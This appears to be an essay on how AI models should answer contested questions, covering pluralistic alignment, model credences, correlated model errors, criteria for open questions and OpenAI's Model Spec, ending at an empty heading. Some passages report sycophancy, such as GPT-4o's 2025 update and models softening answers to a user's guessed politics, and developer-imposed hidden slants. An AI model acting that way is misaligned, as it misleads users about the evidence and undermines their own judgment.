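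In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Wu and Bodhwani organised their survey of the field around the same aims and also asked whose views define success. They sorted 29 works by aim and by the group of people each was meant to represent, which gave 38 entries. Covering reasonable views, the aim most relevant to a default answer, received the least attention among the works that met their criteria. It had four entries, compared with 16 for specified viewpoints and 18 for matching a distribution.

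Covering reasonable views fits permissivism best, but the fit depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Permissivism supports only the first test. Under the second, a popular belief could qualify even if the evidence counted heavily against it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest that a model state how much support each answer has. Someone who accepts uniqueness could also endorse covering reasonable views, as a precaution while the right answer is unknown.

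Wu and Bodhwani distinguish two ways such an answer can fail. Coverage is the share of supported views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that have support. If people defend four positions on a question and a model lists five, including three of those four, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A model could raise its coverage by listing everything anyone might say, but its validity would fall.

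Matching a population's distribution does not presuppose any theory of rational belief, because the number of people who hold a view does not measure how well the evidence supports it. Conciliationism comes closest to counting heads, but it gives weight to people's competence and independence, which a headcount ignores. In conversation, this aim would also work rather like White's pill. If 60% of a population expected job losses, the model would tell about six users in ten, chosen at random, that jobs would disappear and tell the rest that they would not. Matching the distribution makes more sense for simulating a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues had in mind.

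A model can match overall support for an option perfectly and still make large errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that reversed the two figures would still get the overall 50% right.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to move models from matching towards covering. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that trained models give longer responses, which combine information the original model would have spread over several replies. This is an improvement for a user who asks only once.

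Answering from a specified viewpoint fits a permissivism based on epistemic standards, since the model can work out what someone with Clara's standards should believe. But it doesn't require permissivism. A student who thinks only one view of euthanasia is rational may still want to know what a Catholic bishop would say about it. The model then describes a viewpoint without endorsing it, much as someone can read a sentence aloud without asserting it. Models' judgments of other speakers reflect this difference. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." With reasoning switched on, the models' acceptance rate was on average 53 percentage points higher when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet than when she was asserting it.

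### Does a model have beliefs to report?

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that when a model writes that the chance of rain is 70%, those words are a probable continuation of the text, not a report of a credence. He concludes that Aumann's theorem does not apply to models and that a difference between two of them is only "pseudo-disagreement". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that a language model has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim.

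Recent experiments make it harder to dismiss talk of models' credences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They put each case to the model in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, bets at stated odds, and decisions with stated costs. They inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

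Other tests suggest the same. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that the probabilities models report in medical cases don't fully capture the information their decisions reveal, though the gaps are small for the strongest models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities seldom obey the rules of coherence exactly but usually need only modest adjustments to do so, which is also true of people's probabilities.

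This evidence does not show that a model believes things as a person does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) mentions a proposal by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein that an attribution of belief should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One successful prediction cannot establish all four. For a default answer, though, the behavioural sense of credence is probably enough, because a user who hears "80%" mainly needs to know that the model would give compatible advice about a bet or a hiring decision. The experiments have not yet shown that models do this on questions that divide experts, such as the minimum wage.

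Konigsberg also denies that models have private evidence. He sees two models with different training as different ways of turning inputs into outputs, not as two observers who have seen different things, and concludes that their divergence is no evidence about the world. That conclusion goes too far, because disagreement can be evidence even when neither side has private evidence. In the restaurant case, both diners see the same bill, yet their disagreement gives each a good reason to doubt their own sum. Similarly, when two models with good records give different answers, at least one has probably gone wrong, and a user who was relying on either should be less confident.

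### A peer, an expert or a summary of others?

If accuracy is what matters in disagreement, as Christensen now thinks, a model can be your peer on any subject where its record is as good as yours. Some philosophers have based the duty to conciliate on people's accountability to each other, which would seem to exclude machines, because a chatbot cannot hold you to account. Chaturvedi and Kashyap criticise this view in *Conciliation without Command*. The case of the doctor who has taken a drug supports their criticism, since she has to recheck the dose whether or not anyone can demand it of her.

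Track records differ by subject and go out of date quickly. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models with the forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. Over 568 questions, the models' average squared error was between 0.16 and 0.18, while the crowd's was 0.084. Those models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the best AI systems as approaching skilled human forecasters. Most people who ask about the minimum wage know far less of the research than a current model does, so for them the model is more like an expert than a peer.

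Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities. He argues that users should add an authority's output to their own reasons, not replace those reasons with it. He thinks users should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but not if the question is outside the system's validated area, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system probably missed.

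On a contested question, the condition about conflicting authorities nearly always applies. Whatever verdict a model gives on the minimum wage, some economist with a comparable claim to reliability will reject it. So Lange's rule might give you a reason to accept a system's reading of an X-ray, but it gives you none to accept a model's verdict on the minimum wage. You could still defer to the model's account of what economists disagree about, since economists on both sides might accept that account.

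Perhaps a model is better understood as a summary of what other people would say. In a talk abstract in a UC Irvine (2026) booklet, the philosopher Ted Mark treats a model's outputs as indirect reports of what some speaker would say. One condition for relying on such a report is that the speaker is an authority on the subject. These reports work well when all the authorities would say much the same thing. But Dube and Neumark would answer the minimum wage question differently, so a report of what "an economist" would say has no definite content until the model specifies which economists.

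Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system may be both an instrument and an expert. If so, a model could summarize views on contested questions and answer as an expert on settled ones, provided its answers make clear which it is doing.

### One speaker or many?

A model can talk to a union organiser and a restaurant owner at the same time, and play a different character for each. Smolin and Wilder note that an inferred belief might belong to the underlying model, to one running conversation, or to the character. To compare these possibilities, they let a model reason for a while, then split the conversation into branches and measured how closely the branches' beliefs agreed. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so two conversations with the same model can have different credences.

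It may therefore be right to treat the conversations as separate speakers when asking what each one "believes". But a second conversation adds little independent evidence that an answer is correct, because the conversations share the same training and are likely to share its errors.

### Why five advisers can be worth little more than one

Averaging several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each adviser's error has a variance of v, the average of their estimates has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For independent advisers, this is just v / n. So the number of independent advisers who would do equally well is

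effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five advisers correlated at 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more advisers hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 5 advisers | Worth of 100 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.70 among ten copies of one small model, which made them only as informative as about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market in which the copies traded was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Training on preferences contributed to the correlation. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a smaller version and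 from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

Asking models from several companies helps less than you might expect, because they tend to make similar errors. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when newer models judged pairs of answers, six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. Adding five weaker models raised the figure to 3.83, though more independence did not always make the majority verdict more accurate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 models was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

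Part of this correlation may come from how difficult the questions are. Two competent forecasters will both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither has influenced the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) therefore argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement you would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions you include. That should make people careful about the exact figures, but three chatbots agreeing still gives a user much less than three independent confirmations.

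The larger worry is that people who consult the same models will start to make the same errors. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of framing problems and weighing evidence, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns of a shrinking set of viewpoints. Spiro looked for such an effect among forecasters on Metaculus after the launch of ChatGPT and did not find one. But the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The result is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot because they know nothing about a subject.

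Permissivists already had a reason to worry about popular sources, and defenders of uniqueness should worry too. If everyone adopts the same mistaken credence, nobody is left to disagree with it, and disagreement is one of the main ways people discover mistakes. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue similarly in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that when companies building models settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, they may discard the judgment of the people who know most, even on questions with a correct answer.

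Shared errors also create a problem for the conciliationist's default answer. Suppose the errors of 100 economists have a correlation of 0.2, so their pooled opinion is worth about 4.8 independent ones. If they all start consulting the same model and the correlation rises to 0.8, their pooled opinion will be worth only about 1.2. A model that then reports this opinion will partly be repeating its own earlier answers, and users will take the agreement as confirmation.

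## Which questions should a model treat as open?

A model should present more than one answer as reasonable when a question is open and just give the answer when it is settled, so it needs some way to tell which is which. A range of credences suits questions about the minimum wage, but it would mislead users about the shape of the Earth.

Teachers had to decide which questions to treat as open long before AI models did. Philosophers of education distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, from nondirective teaching, which aims only to help them understand it. They have proposed several criteria for choosing between the two.

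### Do many people disagree?

On the social criterion, which these philosophers call behavioural, a question is open if many people disagree about it. A teacher who follows this criterion doesn't have to judge who is right, and parents can't easily accuse the school of taking sides.

Tes' *How should we handle controversy in the classroom?* (2021) gives an example of what this criterion can lead to. William Latson, a headteacher in Florida, told a parent that he had to stay neutral on whether the Holocaust happened because not everyone believes it did, and he lost his job. The British philosopher Robert Dearden had warned in 1981 that the criterion encourages people to confuse what is true with what some group regards as true.

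A supporter could answer that a handful of deniers is too few to count. The American education scholars Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy look for questions with a real place in politics, such as those on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. This test excludes Holocaust denial, but it could admit a false claim about vaccines if a party put one in its platform. Hess doesn't let politics override settled facts, though. In 2017 she told the education magazine Kappan that it would be "highly problematic" to have students debate whether climate change is occurring.

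The criterion also misses open questions that few people care about. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) quotes the philosopher Michael Hand, who observes that some questions are too remote from people's concerns to cause much dispute, even though they would be "bizarre to teach as settled."

### Do public values settle it?

On the political criterion, a moral question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, do not imply an answer. A teacher could say that racial discrimination is wrong, because equal rights rule it out, but should stay neutral on moral questions that the state leaves to individuals.

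Hand objects that this confuses advice with force. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to Hand's work, gives the example of healthy eating. The state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools can reasonably recommend them. So limits on what the state may enforce are a poor guide to what a teacher may recommend, and an even poorer guide to what a chatbot may recommend, since adults can close it whenever they like.

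Anders and Shudak add that public values change. In their account, the public saw divorce first as clearly wrong, then as controversial, and then as clearly acceptable, so the criterion would have had teachers condemn it in one generation and accept it in another. John Petrovic, who defends the criterion, bases it on liberal principles such as equality and freedom, which need not change with opinion. This version is better, but people disagree about what the principles imply. For example, freedom seems to support letting a dying person choose euthanasia, while the state's duty to protect life seems to support a ban.

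### Are contrary views contrary to reason?

Dearden preferred the epistemic criterion, which counts a question as open if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Hand has defended this criterion since 2007, most recently in *Revisited* (2026), arguing that the main aim of education is to make students think and act rationally.

Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds two arguments in Hand's work. The first is that if a teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive, students will learn that decisive evidence is no reason to believe something. The second is that a teacher who persuades students of a claim that the evidence leaves undecided must have used something other than evidence, which is indoctrination.

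Tillson rejects both. Against the first, Warnick and Smith (2014) point out that students whose teacher withholds the answer to a maths problem conclude that they should work it out. Against the second, Tillson argues that evidence can make a belief rational without making its denial irrational, as permissivists also think. A teacher could then use honest reasons to persuade students of a view on an open question.

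Tillson still accepts the criterion for "momentous" claims, where being wrong does serious harm. People who know something like this have a duty to volunteer it. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, for example, it would be wrong for them to tell smokers only when asked. If a parent says they are delaying a vaccination for fear of autism and asks only about dates, a model should still say that vaccines don't cause autism. But it doesn't need to explain that the Earth is round to a user who wants a joke about the flat Earth.

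If uniqueness is true, strictly speaking no question is open, but its defenders can still ask whether both sides are reasonable by ordinary human standards.

A question can also be partly open. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from Ben's 0.63 to Clara's 0.90 that a $17 minimum wage would reduce employment. A model should then treat it as settled that a reduction is more likely than not, and treat how likely it is as open.

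The criterion is hardest to apply to moral questions. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand considers three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, finds none of them rationally defensible, and concludes that schools should teach that the acts are acceptable. Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, accuses Hand of over-confidence. This doesn't show that any of the three arguments is good, but over-confidence is a real danger, since many people in 1950 would have been just as sure that the arguments on Hand's side were indefensible.

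### Due weight and false balance

Wikipedia's volunteers follow a rule called due weight, which they can apply without settling every argument themselves. An article covers the significant views found in reliable published sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. Views held by tiny minorities get little or no space, so the main article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Because editors look at published sources rather than public opinion, they avoid the main fault of the social criterion.

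But a view's prominence doesn't always match the strength of its evidence. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote in 2003 that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong on Wikipedia, even if it is true and you can prove it. This rule is sensible for volunteers who can't check proofs, but a model that followed it would have to ignore a correct discovery until more people accepted it. Editors also have to agree on which sources are reliable, and the two sides are often arguing about exactly that.

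*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes choosing the answer that all sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible. It calls this a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy, but the method surveys people instead of sources. On a question like vaccines and autism, it could reward an answer for being gentle about a false belief. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests only questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and leaves out whether climate change is occurring. This requires someone to separate questions about values from questions of fact before testing begins.

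Psychologists have measured what happens when journalists treat a settled question as open. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many members of an expert panel took each side, using real verdicts from film critics and economists. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side, knowing that Koehler had chosen the comments this way. These participants distinguished less clearly than the others between topics on which the experts largely agreed and topics that divided them. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy, even when agreement was strong.

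In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when they also read the consensus view or the contrarian was not an expert. A partial remedy was to tell people afterwards which view most of the evidence supports. This prevented the drop and made people more confident of the consensus than before.

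This result and Koehler's can both be right if stating the consensus helps and a matched pair of quotations still does some harm. They seem to conflict because the people who read the comments in Koehler's study also saw the exact numbers, but he compared them with people who saw only the numbers. On a settled question, a model should therefore state the consensus clearly and avoid giving each side a paragraph of the same length.

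A model can't learn from these experiments which questions are settled, because the researchers decided that in advance. The experiments also didn't measure the harm of the opposite mistake, presenting an open question as settled.

### Four kinds of question

Public disagreement about a question is separate from whether the evidence and arguments permit more than one view, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each and shows how a model would treat it under three of the rules.

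| Question | Much public dispute? | More than one reasonable view? | Social criterion | Political criterion | Due weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | No | Open (wrong) | Open (wrong) | Settled |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Yes | Yes | Open | Probably open | Open |
| Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right? | No | Yes | Settled (wrong) | Open | Open |
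| Is the Earth round? | No | No | Settled | Open (wrong) | Settled |

Researchers have discredited the supposed link between vaccines and autism, but many parents still worry about it. Koehler describes earlier studies in which people who read "balanced" newspaper articles on the subject thought experts were less certain and more divided than other readers did. A model that followed the social criterion would repeat the newspapers' mistake with far more people.

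Quantum mechanics predicts the behaviour of atoms and light extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it implies about reality. Some think that every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, while others think only one does. Experiments so far haven't distinguished between the main interpretations, and the public rarely argues about them. If a model treated the lack of public debate as agreement, it might present the interpretation in most textbooks as established fact.

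The political criterion does badly on factual questions because no right or liberty implies anything about vaccines or the shape of the Earth. It gets quantum mechanics right only by accident. This is a reason not to extend the criterion to everything a chatbot might discuss, but its defenders meant it for moral questions, so the objection doesn't apply to using it in ethics lessons.

The third column applies the epistemic criterion, which is the correct standard but isn't easy to apply. Euthanasia counts as open here because a dying person's authority over their own life and the danger to vulnerable patients are both serious considerations, and neither side has shown that the other is weighing them unreasonably. Someone who thinks that intentional killing is always wrong may disagree that the question is open.

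The education scholar Emily Robertson makes a similar division, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. She distinguishes maximum controversy, disagreement between experts and the public, and disagreement only among experts. Rough examples are euthanasia, vaccines and quantum mechanics, respectively.

### Splitting a mixed question

Most political questions combine several smaller questions, so they don't fit into one row of the table. For example, a user might ask whether the United States should tax carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne.

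| Part of the question | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Are people warming the climate? | Factual | Settled |
| Would the tax reduce emissions? | Factual | Direction fairly clear, size uncertain |
| Would poorer households lose money? | Factual | Depends on how the government spends the revenue |
| How much does a tonne of emissions cost society? | Factual and moral | Open |
| How much should people give up now for people born later? | Moral | Open |

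A model can simply answer yes to the first part. On the second, it can say that people burn less fuel when it costs more, but that economists disagree about how much less. On the third, it can say that poorer households could get back more than they pay if the government returned the money in equal payments to everyone, because richer people usually burn more fuel.

The fourth part has a numerical answer that depends on a moral judgment. Suppose a tonne emitted today will do $200 of damage in 100 years. To compare this with a tax paid now, economists shrink future losses by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. At 1% a year, the damage is worth 200 / 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about $74 today. At 2% it is worth about $28, and at 3% about $10. The choice of rate depends partly on a factual question, how much richer people will be in a century, and partly on a moral one, whether a loss matters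 less just because it happens later.

So two people could agree on every prediction about the climate and still disagree about the tax. The one who uses 1% will think $50 is too low, and the one who uses 2% will think it is too high. A model should explain this instead of quoting $28 as the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide. It can tell the user which assumptions support the tax and which count against it, and mention objections the calculation leaves out, such as the view that governments shouldn't use taxes to change how people live.

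A model should treat some factual parts of a contested question as open and some moral parts as settled. What a $17 minimum wage would do is a factual question, and the answer is still uncertain. Whether slavery is wrong is a moral question, and no reasonable person now needs to hear the case for the other side.

### Who decides what is fringe?

Anders and Shudak propose that a question is controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree. This works well for vaccines, where epidemiologists are the obvious people to ask. It works less well for euthanasia, because doctors know about prognosis and philosophers know the arguments, but neither has special authority over how much a dying person's choice should count. And if homeopaths count as the experts on homeopathy, the question of whether it works will always be settled in its favour.

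Tillson also relies on expert consensus, but as a guide for people who have to rely on others' authority. Darwin may have known that evolution was true while most biologists still doubted it. Schoolteachers had not done his research, so they had good reason to wait until biologists agreed. A model is often in the teachers' position, although it can check much more of the evidence than they could.

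Permissivism suggests a test that doesn't depend on counting experts. A view is fringe if the evidence leaves it with a very low credence from every reasonable starting point. To use invented figures, suppose that reasonable priors for a link between vaccines and autism once ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and that all the later studies together were 1,000 times as probable if there was no link. The credences would now lie between about 0.0004 and 0.002, so even someone who began as a believer should have changed their mind. If the studies had been only ten times as probable, the credences would run from 0.04 to 0.19, and it would be unfair to call the view fringe. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to say how strong the evidence is.

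In practice, the company that makes a model decides which questions the model treats as open, through its choice of raters, training text and standing instructions. OpenAI has published its own categories of question. Users can't check most of these choices. That is a good reason for replies to name the main studies and explain what kind of result would reopen the question, so that users can check the reply itself.

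### Different countries

Under the social criterion, which questions count as open depends on the country. Gun ownership divides Americans much more than it divides the Japanese. Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which American opinion is especially divided and recruited participants only in the United States, so their list would need to be changed for use in other countries.

The evidence for a claim doesn't change with local opinion. In 1925 Tennessee prosecuted a teacher under a law against teaching evolution, but fossils supported evolution as strongly there as in London. A model that softened its answer for users in places where many people reject evolution would tell those users less about the world than it told everyone else.

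A model's answers can legitimately differ between places. The effect of a minimum wage depends on local pay, and the law on euthanasia differs between the Netherlands and England. A model may also need to explain more where a claim is unfamiliar or unwelcome. Moral questions that Hand considers closed are the hardest case. Most people in some countries think homosexual acts are wrong, and some governments punish those acts. On the epistemic criterion, a model should give users there the same moral answer as everyone else, and accurately describe the law and local opinion. This is consistent, but it means that a company in California will sometimes contradict most of a country's people on a moral question, which it should do only where the opposing arguments clearly fail.

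### Questions that close

A question can be open one week and settled the next. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications by the obvious method. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. Volker Strassen lowered the best known upper bound on it to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent could not be below 2, because the result has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

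Many experts expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, but they had no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) said that opinions on the matter rested on "a sense of how the world should be". In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Several outside researchers found their own proofs, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gave an explicit method. At that point, a model could still reasonably have said that the answer was between 2 and 2.25 and that many experts expected 2. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The expected answer was far off, since n^2.25 is ten times n² for matrices with 10,000 rows.

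Before the proof, someone who was 80% confident that the exponent was 2 may have been as rational as someone who was 40% confident. Afterwards, anyone who knew of the proof and still thought the exponent was 2 was making a mistake. But decades of articles and lectures still describe 2 as the likely answer, so a model would go on repeating it if it judged views by how often they appear in print or relied only on training text from before November. A model should search for recent results before calling a question open.

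A model also needs a standard for accepting new results. An announcement is not enough. In October, OpenAI withdrew three papers on algebraic geometry because of a sign error, and none of them had been computer-checked. For the exponent of 9/4, OpenAI reports a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof is a good reason to treat the question as closed without waiting for every textbook to change.

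Empirical questions usually close gradually, as one study after another fails to find an effect. It is harder to tell whether a moral question has been settled or people have just changed their minds. Opinion on divorce changed a great deal, but that alone doesn't show which generation was right. The House of Commons rejected the bill on assisted dying, but a vote either way would not have settled the moral question.

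## What do AI companies and governments require of models on controversial topics?

AI companies usually decide in advance what kind of answer their models should give to contested questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of these decisions, while Google, Meta and xAI have published less. Since 2025 the US government has also set conditions for the models it buys, and it has proposed treating some hidden political slants as consumer deception.

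### OpenAI's four kinds of question

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the company's public rules for its models. Under the October 2025 version, a model should by default take an "objective point of view", which means different things for different questions.

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
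| Personal preference | What do you think of anchovy ice cream? | Chat casually and respect the user's taste |
| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, norms and cultural views, generally without taking a stance |
| Grave violation of human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |

OpenAI wants its models to stay neutral on moral questions because it considers forming opinions a core part of human autonomy. A model must therefore never steer users towards its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding facts, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss a subject. This reason doesn't depend on permissivism, since someone who thinks only one view of euthanasia is rational could still want people to reach it by their own reasoning.

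The exception for slavery and genocide appeals to basic rights, as the political criterion for teachers does. It settles few live controversies, because both sides of a debate such as euthanasia can appeal to basic rights. OpenAI also tells models to answer plainly when a question has no moral ambiguity, and gives the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. That example doesn't help a model decide whether a harder question is ambiguous, such as whether parents may smack their children, a practice that many countries have banned and many people still defend.

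The minimum wage also fits the table badly. Its effect on jobs is a factual question, but a model that emphasised only the best-supported estimate would leave out either Ben's credence or Clara's. OpenAI separately asks models to be open about uncertainty, so a model can report a range.

OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy shows the problem with treating a mixed question as a purely moral one. The answer mentions that higher taxes can pay for public services and might discourage investment, and ends by saying that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and values. A user learns what each side argues, but not how much money such taxes have raised or how much investment they have deterred, even though evidence on those questions could favour one side.

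If a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's sample reply has the model flip an imaginary coin and say it landed on "YES". As with White's pill, the answer is arbitrary, but here the user can see that it is.

### When acceptance and evidence conflict

On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants models to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide attention among positions in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". A position's level of acceptance can conflict with its evidential support.

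Suppose a parent asks whether schools should ban sugary snacks to improve pupils' behaviour. Many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, but controlled trials, in which neither parents nor children knew who had eaten sugar, have generally found no such effect. As an invented example, say 70% of people accept the belief and the evidence supports a credence of 0.05 in it. A model that spends 400 words on how sugar affects behaviour could divide them in several ways.

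| Rule for dividing 400 words | Words for the popular belief | Words for the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 280 | 120 |
| Evidence only | 20 | 380 |
| Average of the two shares | 150 | 250 |
| Product of the two shares | 44 | 356 |

A model has to strike some balance, though nobody expects it to count words like this. OpenAI's wording excludes the first two rows, because each ignores either evidence or acceptance, but allows either of the last two. It also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If it means acceptance among people who have studied the trials, the conflict between evidence and acceptance nearly disappears and the rule resembles conciliationism. If the public's acceptance counts instead, the model is partly giving weight to a view because many people hold it.

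OpenAI's first rule works for purely factual questions because it emphasises scientific support. A parent who asks only whether sugar makes children hyperactive should hear that it probably doesn't. Problems arise when a policy question includes a doubtful factual belief. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A model that checked the premise about sugar before discussing the ban would avoid most of the problem.

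In purely moral disagreements, the evidence may give no basis for ranking the positions, so the space each one gets would depend on how many people accept it. In a country where 90% of people oppose euthanasia, the case for it would get a tenth of the answer, although the arguments are the same as in the Netherlands. Giving the strongest argument for each position reduces this problem, since even a tenth of an answer can contain a good argument.

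### Who can change the default

OpenAI gives each of its rules one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a top-level rule in a conversation. The rule to be objective is near the bottom, at the "user" level, so users and developers can override it, but only by asking explicitly. An implicit request can override only the weakest rules, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear.

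A user who asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys should therefore get one, without a refusal or a complaint about housing costs. Developers can also choose a viewpoint for all their users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it should say no and argue against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

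This is a large gap in a policy meant to protect people's ability to form their own opinions. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules to lose users to competitors, but users won't leave a product because of a slant they haven't noticed. The company holds its own products to a higher standard. In ChatGPT, the model must not let outside customisation introduce biases that could undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion.

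OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company leaves so much to users and developers. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for restraint, but OpenAI can't avoid such judgments completely, since someone there decided that slavery is a settled question and euthanasia an open one. The company also promises never to use its own standing instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

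### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the main headings of the Model Spec with five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, shows that the change removed the heading "Seek the truth together", which had covered objectivity and agendas.

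Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, models should still approach questions objectively by default, and users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that a model should not infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarizes the rule as permission to take a side when asked.

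In 2025, the rule's level of authority already barred models from inferring a user's preferred viewpoint, but the ban matters more now that models remember earlier conversations. Suppose a user has asked for help with three union leaflets and then asks what a $17 minimum wage would do to employment. A model that guessed at the user's politics and softened its answer would be sycophantic, even though the user never expressed an opinion. OpenAI has added a section on using such context, and 日本時事新聞 notes that models must separate what a user said from what the model inferred.

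The concern about agendas also appears in the new text on human agency. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, or what a future society should choose, is substituting its own judgment for theirs. Mowshowitz, a commentator who compared the versions, found them similar in philosophy and practice, with OpenAI's "red lines" unchanged. The promise about standing instructions in ChatGPT is one of those red lines, so it should still hold.

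OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style and added rules about care for the people a model's work affects. Under one new rule, which fits permissivism well, the model should briefly explain the main trade-offs when professional norms allow several reasonable approaches and the user may want to compare them. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example about tall athletes in the 2025 version has the same problem.

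Models also don't always follow written rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revised spec as a description of how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that they don't fully behave that way yet. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the rules already prohibited.

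### Anthropic's reticence

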